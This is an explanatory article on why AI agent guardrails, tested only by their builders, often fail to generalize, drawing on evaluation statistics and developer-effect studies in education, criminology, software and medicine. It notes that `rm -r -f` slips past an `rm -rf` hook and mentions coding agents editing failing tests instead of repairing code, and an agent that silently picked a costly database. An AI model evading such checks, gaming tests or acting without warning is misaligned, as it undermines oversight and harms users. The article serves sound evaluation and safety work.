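# Why results from safety tools tested only by their builders often fail to generalize

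## Guardrails, error rates and what it means for a result to generalize

A guardrail is a rule, check or classifier added to an AI system to stop harmful inputs, outputs or actions. Its builder, the person or organisation that makes it, is usually the first to test it, and for many guardrails that test is the only one on record. A result generalizes if it also holds for people, projects and AI models that were not part of the test. Results that fail to generalize were a problem in medicine, education research and software engineering long before AI, and most of the vocabulary for the problem comes from those fields.

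Guardrails matter most for agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files and operate other software as well as write text. An agent can make mistakes that a chatbot can't, such as deleting all the files in a folder.

### Three kinds of guardrail

The simplest guardrail is a written rule. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code take standing instructions from a file in the project, to which the project's owners can add any rule. *AgentGuard* (2026), which derives rules from records of coding agents going wrong, includes a rule that the agent may edit a failing test only if the user explicitly asked for a test correction. Otherwise, the agent must repair the program. Such a rule adds text to the model's input. It does not change the agent's permissions, and nothing intercepts the action if the model does not follow the rule. The software developer Crosley, in *Claude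 Code Hooks Explained*, describes written instructions as suggestions that a model usually follows.

A code check runs outside the model. Claude Code lets users attach short scripts, called hooks, that run before the agent uses a tool. Anthropic's documentation gives a script that denies any command containing the text `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and its contents without asking for confirmation. Another script, in Anthropic's guide to hooks, blocks edits to any file whose path contains `.env`, `package-lock.json` or `.git/`. Such a check gives the same result every time, but it matches characters rather than meaning. The command blocked in the documentation's example clears a temporary build folder, which would be harmless in most projects. The command `rm -r -f` does the same thing as `rm -rf` but would pass because it doesn't contain the forbidden text.

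A classifier estimates whether a prompt, an answer or an action is harmful. Llama Guard, one of several that *guardscope* (2026) lists in its overview of controls on agents, is a language model used only for screening. Many builders combine different kinds of guardrail. The system in *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) first applies a code check that takes 0.1 milliseconds. Most of what passes then goes to a small language model, which takes about 800 milliseconds. The builders had trained this model further on 273 actions from live sessions, each labelled "block" or "allow". A classifier can catch a harmful command in a form that nobody thought to list. But people can't find its mistakes by reading its code, so almost everything they know about it comes from testing.

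### Error rates

Suppose an evaluator puts 1,000 agent actions through a classifier, and people have labelled 50 of them harmful. The counts here are invented.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that the guardrail lets through, here 5 of 50, or 10%. Recall is the remaining share of harmful cases, those that it blocks, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks, here 38 of 950, or 4%. Precision is the share of blocked cases that are harmful, here 45 of 83, or 54%.

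One error rate means little without the other, since a guardrail that blocks everything has a false negative rate of zero. Builders often publish only the more favourable rate. In *Position*, a critique of safety evaluations for language models, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) found that few publications on defences fully report how often the defences refuse harmless requests. Test sets for measuring these refusals exist, with prompts such as how to stab a balloon so that it pops.

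Precision depends on the mix of cases as well as on the guardrail. With the same error rates as in the table, precision rises to 96% on a test of 500 harmful and 500 harmless actions. In an office where one action in a thousand is harmful, the same guardrail makes 90 correct blocks and 3,996 wrong ones for every 100,000 actions, a precision of about 2%. A builder who uses a balanced test set can therefore count everything correctly and still report a much higher precision than users will get where harmful actions are rare.

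### Four ways for a conclusion to fail

*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), a textbook on experiments outside the laboratory, distinguishes four kinds of validity. Each concerns a different inference, and a study can be sound on three and fail on the fourth.

Statistical conclusion validity (statistical validity for short) concerns whether the treatment and the outcome vary together, and how strongly. Suppose a team records three incidents of deleted files in the month before it installs a guardrail and one in the month after. If the guardrail did nothing and the months were otherwise alike, each of the four incidents was equally likely to fall in either month, and a split at least this favourable to the guardrail would occur 5 times in 16.

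Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the difference. A guardrail's effect is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened in the same case without it. As Shadish and colleagues point out, nobody can observe the second outcome, called the counterfactual, so researchers can only approximate it with a comparison. If the team added its rule in the same week that it moved to a newer model, either change could have caused a fall in incidents. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts the four validities to trials of AI use, lists mid-study model updates as a threat to internal validity and recommends fixing the model version for the length of the trial.

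Construct validity concerns whether the names used in a study accurately describe what was measured. A builder might count the commands that the `rm -rf` script denied and call the total "data losses prevented", even though most of those commands would only have cleared build folders. The label "harmful" can be inaccurate in the same way, because evaluators commonly leave it to another language model, called a judge, to decide whether an answer was harmful. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. Changing the judge can therefore change a guardrail's score.

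External validity concerns whether a causal relationship holds across different people, settings, treatments and measurements. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a system for keeping an agent to its assigned job, provides an example. In its builders' own trials, a classifier they had trained for the task did well on agents represented in its training data, but worse on agents not represented there and when an agent's job changed. The builders chose a general-purpose language model as their classifier instead.

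A result can be real where it was first found and still not hold elsewhere. In the late 1990s Judah Folkman's team in Boston reported that a drug named Endostatin shrank tumours. Other respected laboratories could not reproduce the effect, even with drug shipped from Folkman's laboratory. According to Shadish and colleagues, they succeeded only after visiting Boston to learn how to make, store and handle the drug and at what depth and angle to inject it. The original team had not known which of these details mattered. The builder of a guardrail is in much the same position, with habits of phrasing, configuration and use that never get written down.

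For most social policy, Shadish and colleagues prefer a loose standard, under which a result generalizes if the effect keeps its direction, even if its size varies from place to place. They make an exception for outcomes such as death, where small differences in size matter. This exception mostly applies to guardrails too. Almost any guardrail blocks some harmful actions, so the direction of the effect is seldom in doubt. The size matters because a user deciding how much freedom to give an agent needs to know whether the false negative rate is 10% or 50%.

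### Naming the population

A claim that a guardrail's results generalize is a claim about a population, so it should name the users, projects, models, tasks and period it covers. "This guardrail blocks 90% of destructive commands" names none of them. The test behind it supports only a narrower claim, such as "From March to May, this guardrail blocked 90% of the destructive commands that one coding agent, running on one model, attempted in eight Python projects at our company." *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this kind of statement, together with the further evidence that a wider claim would need, and treats a single study as information about one configuration.

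Adding more test cases of the same kind does not extend a result to other kinds of input. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an extreme example. If a tool fails only on inputs that the test almost never samples but that make up almost all real use, it can score perfectly and still fail almost constantly in use. This is a logical extreme, not a forecast, but it shows that any inference from test results to real use assumes that the two are similar. Kaur also compared two well-known collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. Because the queries came from ordinary use, the comparison does not show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks.

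### Five jobs, often one builder

The same builder often writes a safety tool, chooses the test cases, labels them as harmful or harmless, runs the test and reports the result, and can unintentionally bias the result at each step. Builders tend to choose cases that cover the harms they had in mind when they wrote the tool. If they have seen the guardrail block a borderline action, they have a reason to label that action harmful. They can also fix a fault and rerun the test, and leave a run that went badly out of the report.

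*MAS-Guard* (2026), a guardrail for systems of one or more agents, shows how building and testing can overlap even in careful work. Its builders selected the risks to cover from a public list and wrote prompts that tell a language model how to spot them. They then had an automated agent study the failures, propose revisions and check each one on a separate set of cases. Keeping that set separate is good practice, but the results on it helped decide which revisions to keep. The set is therefore not held-out data, a term for cases that played no part in building or tuning the guardrail.

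The choice of cases is probably the hardest part of an evaluation for outsiders to check afterwards. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that used as few as 40 or 50 prompts from larger collections, in many cases with little or no explanation of how the researchers had chosen them.

Builders can hand over the jobs in a test one at a time. A colleague who has not seen the guardrail's decisions can label the cases, and another group can supply them. Independent evaluation goes further, because the tester did not build the guardrail, chooses the cases and can publish an unfavourable result. Kaur argues that better methods cannot remove the conflict of interest in a self-run test and that only independent evaluation addresses it. Researchers in other fields have measured the gap between builders' and outsiders' results, which is known as the developer effect.

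### Intervals, clean runs and repeats

A rate from a test is an estimate, and a confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with it. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples. The standard choice for proportions from small tests is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is calculated from exact binomial probabilities. In the table above, the guardrail missed 5 of 50 harmful actions, a rate of 10% with an interval from 3% to 22%. The false positive rate is based on 950 cases, so its interval is much narrower, at roughly 3% to 5%. A test of 1,000 actions can therefore measure the rate of wrongful blocks much more precisely than the rate of missed harm. Even 150 harmful prompts leave a wide range. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, 75 of 150 attacks succeed, and the interval runs from 42% to 58%.

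Builders often report no failures at all, and zero needs an interval too. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate still compatible with the clean record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this exact form for small medical trials. The upper limit is 63% after three clean runs, 26% after ten and 1% after 300. For n above about 30, the formula is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the results were compatible with a true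 risk as high as 0.4% or 12%.

A clean test result is still evidence, but its strength depends on the harm rate the test needs to rule out. Kaur calculates that 299 clean prompts make a true harm rate of 1% implausible. If the true rate is 0.1%, however, a 520-prompt test will still find no harm 59% of the time.

For a false negative rate, n in these formulas is the number of harmful attempts, not the total number of agent actions. A project may log 10,000 agent actions without an incident, but if only three of them were harmful attempts, the upper bound on the false negative rate is still 63%.

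The test cases also have to be independent. Running one scenario ten times gives less information about how a guardrail handles new inputs than running ten different scenarios. The `rm -rf` script gives the same answer to the same command every time, so nine of the ten runs add nothing. A written rule or a classifier built on a language model can give different answers to the same input, so repeats show how consistent it is on that input, but very little about how it handles others. Statisticians measure the lost information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With a correlation of 0.5, ten scenarios repeated ten times each give 100 runs but an effective sample size of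 about 18.

Real correlations can be higher than that. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven language models judge ten times per item whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. On the main part of their test set, ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and under their statistical model, further repeats could not have raised that figure above two. This was not a safety task, but a classifier that screens the same prompt ten times does much the same thing. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that language models express, put 225 short scenarios to each model 30 times. Counting every run as a separate case would have given 6,750 cases instead of 225 and made the error margins about 5.5 times too narrow.

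Prompts written from a single template raise the same difficulty, since they tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur also applies this reasoning to human attackers, counting a hundred probes by one expert as a single trial when each probe is adjusted in light of the last. A second trial requires starting over with a different operator or random seed.

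## What happens when outsiders retest a builder's product

Researchers have looked for the developer effect in education, criminology, software engineering and medicine. Its size varies widely between these fields, and researchers disagree about its causes. Education allows the most direct comparison because one public archive holds studies by both developers and outsiders, sometimes of the same product.

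### The same teaching programme in two kinds of study

The US Department of Education launched the What Works Clearinghouse in 2002 to help schools decide which teaching programmes to buy. Its experts select studies that compare students who took part in a programme with students who did not. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) used these studies to test whether results depend on who runs the study. They counted a study as the developer's if the developer had carried it out or paid for it, even if a university team did the work. According to a 2019 article in The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, an early draft covered 96 independent studies and 73 developer studies of reading and mathematics programmes. Many studies did not disclose their funders, so Wolf often had to contact the researchers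 to find out.

Education researchers usually state a result as an effect size, which is the difference between the average scores of the programme and comparison groups, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. With an effect size of 0.2, the average student in the programme scores higher than about 58% of the comparison students. Wolf and colleagues found that, for the same programme, developer studies produced effect sizes 1.7 times as large as independent studies did. At that ratio, a programme with an effect size of 0.10 in independent studies would show about 0.17 in its developer's studies. The statistical model behind the ratio adjusts for other influences on results. For instance, tutoring tends to produce larger gains than a whole-class curriculum, and small studies tend to report larger gains than big ones.

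Developers' results don't seem to be higher merely because companies pay mainly for studies of their best products. If that were the cause, the gap should shrink when developer and independent studies of the same programme are compared. It did not shrink for the 18 programmes in the draft that had both kinds of study. Developers' results were 80% higher for these programmes, compared with 70% higher across the whole sample. Eighteen programmes are too few to draw conclusions from the difference between 70% and 80%.

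The causes are less certain, but Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers are more likely than independent researchers to leave disappointing results unpublished. A government agency or foundation that funds a study expects a report whatever the outcome, while a company can "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away", Wolf told The Hechinger Report. In *Do EEF trials meet the new 'gold standard'?*, the Education Endowment Foundation, which funds trials in English schools, describes rules that prevent this. It requires an independent evaluator and a published protocol for every trial, and it publishes every result. Two of its evaluations did not go ahead because the developer would not agree to independent evaluation.

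Some developers also drop students from the analysis. Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist, recalled a study that excluded struggling readers from the programme's group if they did not finish the programme. The comparison group kept its struggling readers and their low scores. Wolf found a developer study that removed some students from the programme's group after random assignment. Random assignment makes two groups alike on average. Removing students from only one group undoes this, so the programme can appear to raise scores even if it teaches nothing.

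### Tests written by interested parties

Many developers also write their own tests. The Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* reports Cheung and Slavin's (2016) analysis of 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes. Effects were roughly twice as large on the experimenters' own tests as on independent ones. Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin later examined this pattern in 1,553 effect sizes from 373 studies in the What Works Clearinghouse. They divided the tests into four groups, which EdCentral lists as tests by the programme's developer, tests by the study's authors, independent tests of a whole subject, and independent tests of one part of a subject.

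Tests made by people with a possible stake in the programme again showed larger effects than independent tests. Differences in study quality, students or how faithfully the programme was delivered did not explain the gap. Wolf and Harbatkin concluded that the two kinds of test overlap only slightly in what they measure. Shadish and colleagues would call this a failure of construct validity. Researchers can be right that students improved on the developer's reading test but wrong to conclude that they became better readers.

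Over-alignment is the obvious possible explanation for larger effects on researchers' own tests. Someone who knows the lessons may write a few questions that closely repeat them, and students may improve greatly on those questions and barely at all on the rest. Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, looked for this pattern in the answers to individual questions from 32 randomized trials. Before they accounted for it, effects were 0.14 standard deviations larger on researchers' own tests than on independent ones. Tests on which the effect varied more from question to question did show larger effects overall, but allowing for this only reduced the gap to 0.12, leaving about 85% of it unexplained. Still, in one trial they cite, removing a single question cut the measured effect by 40%.

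Gilbert and Soland also point out that an independent test can be too broad to measure what a programme taught. If a course covers 40 science words, a national reading test may contain none of them, so the course's own test is a better check on whether students learned the words. But the school was probably paying for students to be able to read a science textbook, and the course's test is a poor check on that.

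### Bias or better delivery

Criminologists have debated the developer effect for longer than researchers in most fields. In 2005, Anthony Petrosino and Haluk Soydan reviewed 50 earlier meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) of programmes meant to reduce reoffending. Twelve had tested whether the evaluator's influence over the programme mattered, and 11 of those reported larger effects when the evaluator was more involved. They then ran their own meta-analysis of 300 randomized trials and found the same pattern. Programmes reduced reoffending substantially when their developers tested them, but had no effect on average when independent evaluators did.

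In 2009, Manuel Eisner set out two explanations for why developers get better results than independent evaluators. On the "cynical" view, developers have money, reputation or beliefs at stake, and these interests influence choices throughout a study, from who takes part to which outcomes they publish. On the "high fidelity" view, developers get better results because they deliver the programme better. They train the staff and fix sessions that go wrong, whereas independent trials often test the programme under ordinary conditions with staff who have other duties. If the cynical view is right, the programme never worked as well as reported, but if the high fidelity view is right, it did, and buyers could get the same results by copying what the developer did, as the laboratories that finally reproduced Folkman's results had to.

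Joseph Durlak and Emily DuPre (2008) reviewed more than 500 studies of prevention programmes and concluded that well-delivered programmes have effects two to three times as large as badly delivered ones. A difference that large could account for the whole ratio of 1.7 from education without any bias, so the high fidelity view is plausible on size alone. But few of the studies on either side recorded delivery in enough detail to check whether it explains the ratio.

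Independent trials can help separate the explanations by showing whether the effect grows as delivery improves. Two of Eisner's examples support opposite conclusions. Reconnecting Youth was a group programme for teenagers at high risk of drug use, and its developers had reported good results. Independent evaluators found that it increased harmful behaviour, and that it did more harm where staff followed the programme more closely, so poor delivery cannot explain the result. In the developers' study, far more people had refused to take part in the programme's group than in the comparison group, so the two groups probably differed from the start. Project ALERT, a drug-prevention course for schools, fits the high fidelity view better. Independent evaluators first found no effect. When they later took account of who had led the lessons, they found that the course reduced cigarette and marijuana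 use in groups whose leaders were more conscientious, sociable and confident. This second analysis deserves less weight than the first because it followed a null result.

In another kind of retest, the developer delivers the programme and someone else measures the outcome. Something close to this happened with restorative justice, in which offenders meet their victims. Lawrence Sherman and Heather Strang ran four randomized trials in Canberra and analysed the results themselves. On average, the meetings had no effect on reconvictions. They then directed seven trials in Britain, with Joanna Shapland's team at Sheffield University as the independent evaluator, and there the offenders assigned to meetings had 27% fewer reconvictions. Sherman and Strang presented this as a negative developer effect, because the outsiders found better results than the developers had. But the British trials also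 involved different offenders and a more stable staff. Sherman had also described himself as the independent evaluator in Canberra, so it is not obvious whether a later reviewer should classify him as a developer or an evaluator.

The British trials also show that independence is a matter of degree. Shapland's draft report counted how many offenders were reconvicted. Sherman, one of the people who ran the programme, suggested counting the number of reconvictions too. Shapland added that analysis, and the result was statistically significant and favourable. The suggestion may well have been right, and developers are normally allowed to comment on drafts, but the independent report now included a favourable result from an analysis that a developer had proposed. Independent evaluators can also have their own interests. Sherman and Strang warn that some may want to bring down a popular programme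 because a negative finding attracts more attention.

None of the work described here randomized who delivered a programme and who evaluated it, which would be the most informative design. A more practical check is to compare developers' results with outsiders', using only trials that had a public protocol and reported every planned outcome. If the gap between them disappeared, selective reporting would be the likely cause. If it remained, differences in how the programme was delivered would become the better explanation, though favourable samples and tests designed by the developers could still contribute.

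Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, searched the literature from 1966 to 2011 for studies of instruments that clinicians use to estimate whether a patient or prisoner will become violent. These instruments are closer to a guardrail than the school example is because, like a classifier, they sort cases into higher and lower risk, and users later find out whether they were right. Studies by the instruments' designers reported predictive accuracy about twice as high as independent studies did. Better delivery could explain less of this gap than it could in a school, but it may still contribute, because a person has to fill in the form and the designers may be better at it.

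### Who ran the experiment, in software engineering

Defect prediction goes a step further by automating the whole job. A learning algorithm trains on files in which programmers have already found bugs, then classifies other files as likely or unlikely to be faulty, so that testers know where to look first. Most experiments use public data sets, often the same ones. If the algorithm and the data are the same, the results should depend little on who runs the experiment.

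In *Researcher Bias* (2014), Martin Shepperd, David Bowes and Tracy Hall collected 600 results from 42 studies and estimated how much of the variation in accuracy each of several factors accounted for. The research group accounted for 31%, far more than the 1.3% for the choice of classifier, which is what most such studies set out to compare. The 31% does not show that inventors score their own methods too highly, because the groups also include people who only compared existing methods, and a share of variation does not indicate whether any group's scores were too high or too low.

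Chakkrit Tantithamthavorn and colleagues objected that research groups tend to reuse their materials. If one group always works with the same data sets and the same measurements of code, such as file length or number of past changes, it is hard to separate the group's influence from that of its materials statistically. After reducing this overlap in the data, they found that the type of code measurement mattered more than the group. Shepperd and colleagues replied that the reanalysis used only 21% of the original data. With the same method and a larger share of the data, the research group again mattered more than the classifier.

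The reply answers the point about sample size better than the point about overlap. Reanalysing old results cannot fully remove the overlap. That would take an experiment in which several groups applied the same classifiers to the same data. For someone deciding whether to use a tool, the dispute matters less than it appears to. Another team with different habits and data should expect a different score, whether the original group's score reflects its unstated choices or its favourite data sets.

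Many of those choices go unreported. For *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026), Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, including Shepperd, drew a random sample of 101 papers from the roughly 1,585 such experiments they estimate appeared from 2019 to 2023. They checked each paper for nine problems and found 427, with a median of four per paper. Only one paper had none. The total includes both serious problems and minor ones, such as a paper being behind a paywall. In 24 papers, the researchers had not tested their predictions on data kept separate from the training data, and in another seven the auditors could not tell. Only 19 papers linked to the analysis code.

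The auditors also looked at significance tests, which 46 of the papers used. The median number of tests in these papers was 24, and 18 of the papers made no correction for running so many. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, 24 tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one "significant" result 71% of the time. A group that tries several settings, tests many comparisons and shares no code can publish a favourable result in good faith, and outsiders cannot find out which choice produced it.

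### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records in the United States, released a model that continually scores hospital patients' risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites.

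AUC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows how a model's rates of correct and false alarms both rise as the alarm threshold falls. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. At 0.83, the model ranks 17 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order. AUC measures only ranking, so a hospital cannot learn from it where to set the threshold or how many alerts will be false.

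In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations and found an AUC of 0.63, which means the model ranked 37 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order. At the threshold they examined, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged developed it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports both Epic's range and Michigan's figure. It includes three outside studies of the model, covering 11 sites in total. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so no site reached the bottom of Epic's range.

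Part of the gap comes from what each side counted as sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest three causes, including that the model generalized poorly and that Epic had compared its predictions with non-clinical labels. Billing codes are one example of such labels. A code for sepsis depends partly on whether doctors recognized and recorded it, so testing a model against these codes rewards agreement with the doctors and doesn't penalize the model for missing cases they missed too. A clinical definition uses the patient's records instead. The 2026 study's definition requires a suspected infection and a marked worsening in a standard score of organ function.

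The remaining cause is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. A model that raises its score in response will rank the right patients highly, but the doctor learns nothing new from it. This is a form of leakage, because information about the answer has reached the model. Epic may therefore have calculated its AUC correctly and still have given hospitals the wrong impression, because they wanted a warning before the doctor suspected an infection.

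Epic's other models fared better or worse. Patel and colleagues compared the company's figures with pooled results from outside:

| Epic model | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Readmission to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
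| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |

Some of these gaps are due more to which patients were studied than to Epic. Two of the three outside studies of the end-of-life model included only cancer patients, and a model is worse at ranking people whose risks are similar. Among 215,731 people aged 65 or over, the same model had an AUC of 0.82, much closer to Epic's 0.89. The readmission model scored between 0.72 and 0.76 at three Duke University hospitals, in line with Epic's figure, but 0.51 in a small group of patients receiving antibiotics at home. The choice of patients doesn't explain the sepsis model's gap, because all 11 sites tested it on ordinary hospital admissions.

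A single outside test can mislead too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for published outside results on the first sepsis model. When Wong and colleagues retested that model on recent patients in four health systems, its AUC varied from 0.65 to 0.84. The best site's result alone would have suggested that Epic had understated the model's performance. Michigan's 0.63 was a fair result for that site, but it became famous as a measure of the model in general.

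Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of algorithm, addresses earlier criticisms of the method, and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. In a video meeting with Wong and colleagues, Epic reported an AUC between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues' own test covered 227,091 hospital encounters in the four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. The new version beat the old one at every site. This time, the results were close to Epic's reported range at two sites and above it at the other two.

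All four health systems had adjusted the model to local data before the test, so the figures apply only to hospitals that do the same. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 on the model's scale of 0 to 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At each site's threshold, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

The outside test also followed one of the builder's rules. Epic advises ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if a complete blood count is not yet available, because early scores vary so much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring how well the model ranks the patients it can score. But if a hospital wants to know what share of its sepsis cases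 the model will detect, these patients count as misses, and the share at Michigan falls from 60% to 42%.

### Which routes are open to the builder of a guardrail

Builders of guardrails can probably accumulate unpublished failures more easily than developers of school programmes. A trial in schools takes a year or more and many people know about it, while a builder can test a classifier in an hour. Suppose a guardrail misses 20% of harmful actions and its builder runs ten tests, each with 50 new harmful actions. The best of the ten will show a false negative rate of 12% or less two times in three. A builder who publishes only that run and regards the others as debugging has reported a real result. But selection alone produced the gap between 12% and 20%, which is about the size of the developer effect in education.

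Builders can also end up with a favourable sample without intending to. Test runs are hard to score when the agent crashes, the classifier times out or the reply comes back in the wrong format, and dropping them can seem like tidying up. But if a timeout lets a harmful action through, it should count as a miss. The closest parallel is the first-hour rule for the sepsis model, which shows that an independent evaluator who follows the builder's instructions can exclude the same cases the builder did. A report on a guardrail should therefore state how many cases were left out and what happened in each.

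Of the routes these fields have documented, the home-made measure applies most directly, because builders often label the test cases by their own definition of harm. A user who defines harm differently will get a different false negative rate from the same software. The builder's definition is suitable for checking that the guardrail does what its builder intended, but not for supporting a claim about accidents avoided, just as a course's own word list is the wrong test of reading.

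How much closer supervision improves results depends on the type of guardrail. A script that blocks `rm -rf` runs the same way for everybody, so a builder can improve its results only through configuration, such as choosing which commands to cover. Supervision can do more for written rules and classifiers. A builder who reads the logs every day will reword a rule that the model often misapplies. Colleagues who know that the classifier flags certain phrasings will avoid them, which lowers the false positive rate only in that office. Guardrails that require a person to approve risky actions depend most on supervision, because the people who built the approval prompt are likely to read it more carefully than someone seeing it for the fortieth time that day. These results are real, but users who want them have to copy the builder's habits as well as the software.

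None of these fields provides a correction factor for guardrails. Dividing a builder's figure by 1.7 would have given a result that was too low for Epic's deterioration model and far too high for Reconnecting Youth. The size of the gap depended on the product, the measure and the place, and in each case people learned it only by retesting.

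## How incidents are selected as evidence

A retest by outsiders is less useful if they reuse test cases that never represented ordinary use. Many test cases begin as incidents, which are recorded occasions when an AI system did, or nearly did, something harmful or unwanted. Incidents come from real use, but somebody has to notice each failure, log it, keep the record and turn it into a test case, and failures are lost at every step. Those that remain tend to be conspicuous, and conspicuous failures are often the easiest for a guardrail to catch.

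### From a failure to a test case

Some failures take months to notice. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked a coding agent to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill, for a setup that should have cost about $30, and might never have noticed a smaller overcharge.

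Even a failure that somebody notices may go unrecorded. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched the logs of 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Their count misses small bugs that developers quietly fix in the editor. Tang and colleagues point out that some kinds of failure are missed more than others, because people usually complain when an agent ignores an instruction but often just fix minor coding errors.

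Hospital reporting systems can miss most incidents. *Incident reporting systems* cites a study in which staff had reported only 15% of the incidents found in patients' charts. A 2016 review cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* put the figure at about 4%. Logs of AI failures have similar gaps. The ledger of 118 agent failures in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), for example, leaves out minor mistakes that the author corrected in chat. During a rehearsal for the experiments in *Harness or Model?* (2026), a software fault kept the log empty for 28 minutes while 72 paid agent sessions ran.

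Next, somebody decides which records to keep or publish. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) gathered 62 agent incidents for *The CASE Framework*, mostly from a public database and from disclosures by vendors and researchers. They warn that such sources contain too many spectacular failures and too few silent ones, such as a slow decline in quality or a human check that failed without anyone noticing.

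A builder can make a test case only from an incident that can be reproduced, which may require the original prompt, files and model version. Public reports often omit the prompt. *FedReady* (2026) describes a system of AI agents and reports 19 incidents logged during its development, only eight of which had a confirming retry or regression test. The resulting test sets can be small. Anthropic's test of the permission classifier in Claude Code's auto mode included only 52 curated harmful actions.

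### The catch rate in a log

Suppose a builder replays logged incidents through a guardrail and reports the share it catches. This catch rate is the recall on those incidents. For each type of failure i, let f be its share of all failures, l the chance that such a failure passes every filter and enters the log, and c the chance that the guardrail catches it. Then:

true catch rate = Σ fᵢcᵢ

measured catch rate = Σ fᵢlᵢcᵢ / Σ fᵢlᵢ

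The measured rate therefore weights each type of failure by its frequency times its chance of being logged. In an invented example, visible failures make up 20% of the total. People log 90% of them, and the guardrail catches 95%. Quiet failures make up the other 80%, but people log only 5% of them, and the guardrail catches only 20%. For 1,000 failures, the counts are:

| | All failures | Caught, of all failures | Logged | Caught, of those logged |
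|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 200 | 190 | 180 | 171 |
| Quiet | 800 | 160 | 40 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 350 | 220 | 179 |

The builder would report that the guardrail caught 179 of 220 incidents, or 81%, when the true rate is 35%. The confidence interval of 76% to 86% would not reveal this error, and a longer log would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

The gap between the two rates equals the covariance of l and c across all failures, divided by the average of l. If the chance of logging a failure had nothing to do with the chance of catching it, the covariance would be zero and the log would give the right catch rate on average, even if it missed 95% of failures. In practice the two chances probably rise together. For example, a deleted folder is easy to notice, and it is easy to write a rule against commands that delete folders. Builders also write rules for the failures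 they know about, which are the logged ones. The bias can also run the other way. If a builder saves only the cases that got past the guardrail, in order to debug them, the log will make the guardrail look worse than it is.

The example assumes that a visible failure is 18 times as likely to enter the log as a quiet one. Smaller differences can produce a ratio about this large because the chances multiply from step to step. If visible failures are twice as likely to pass each of the four filters (noticing, logging, keeping and turning into a test), they are 16 times as likely to pass them all.

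### Verification bias in medical tests

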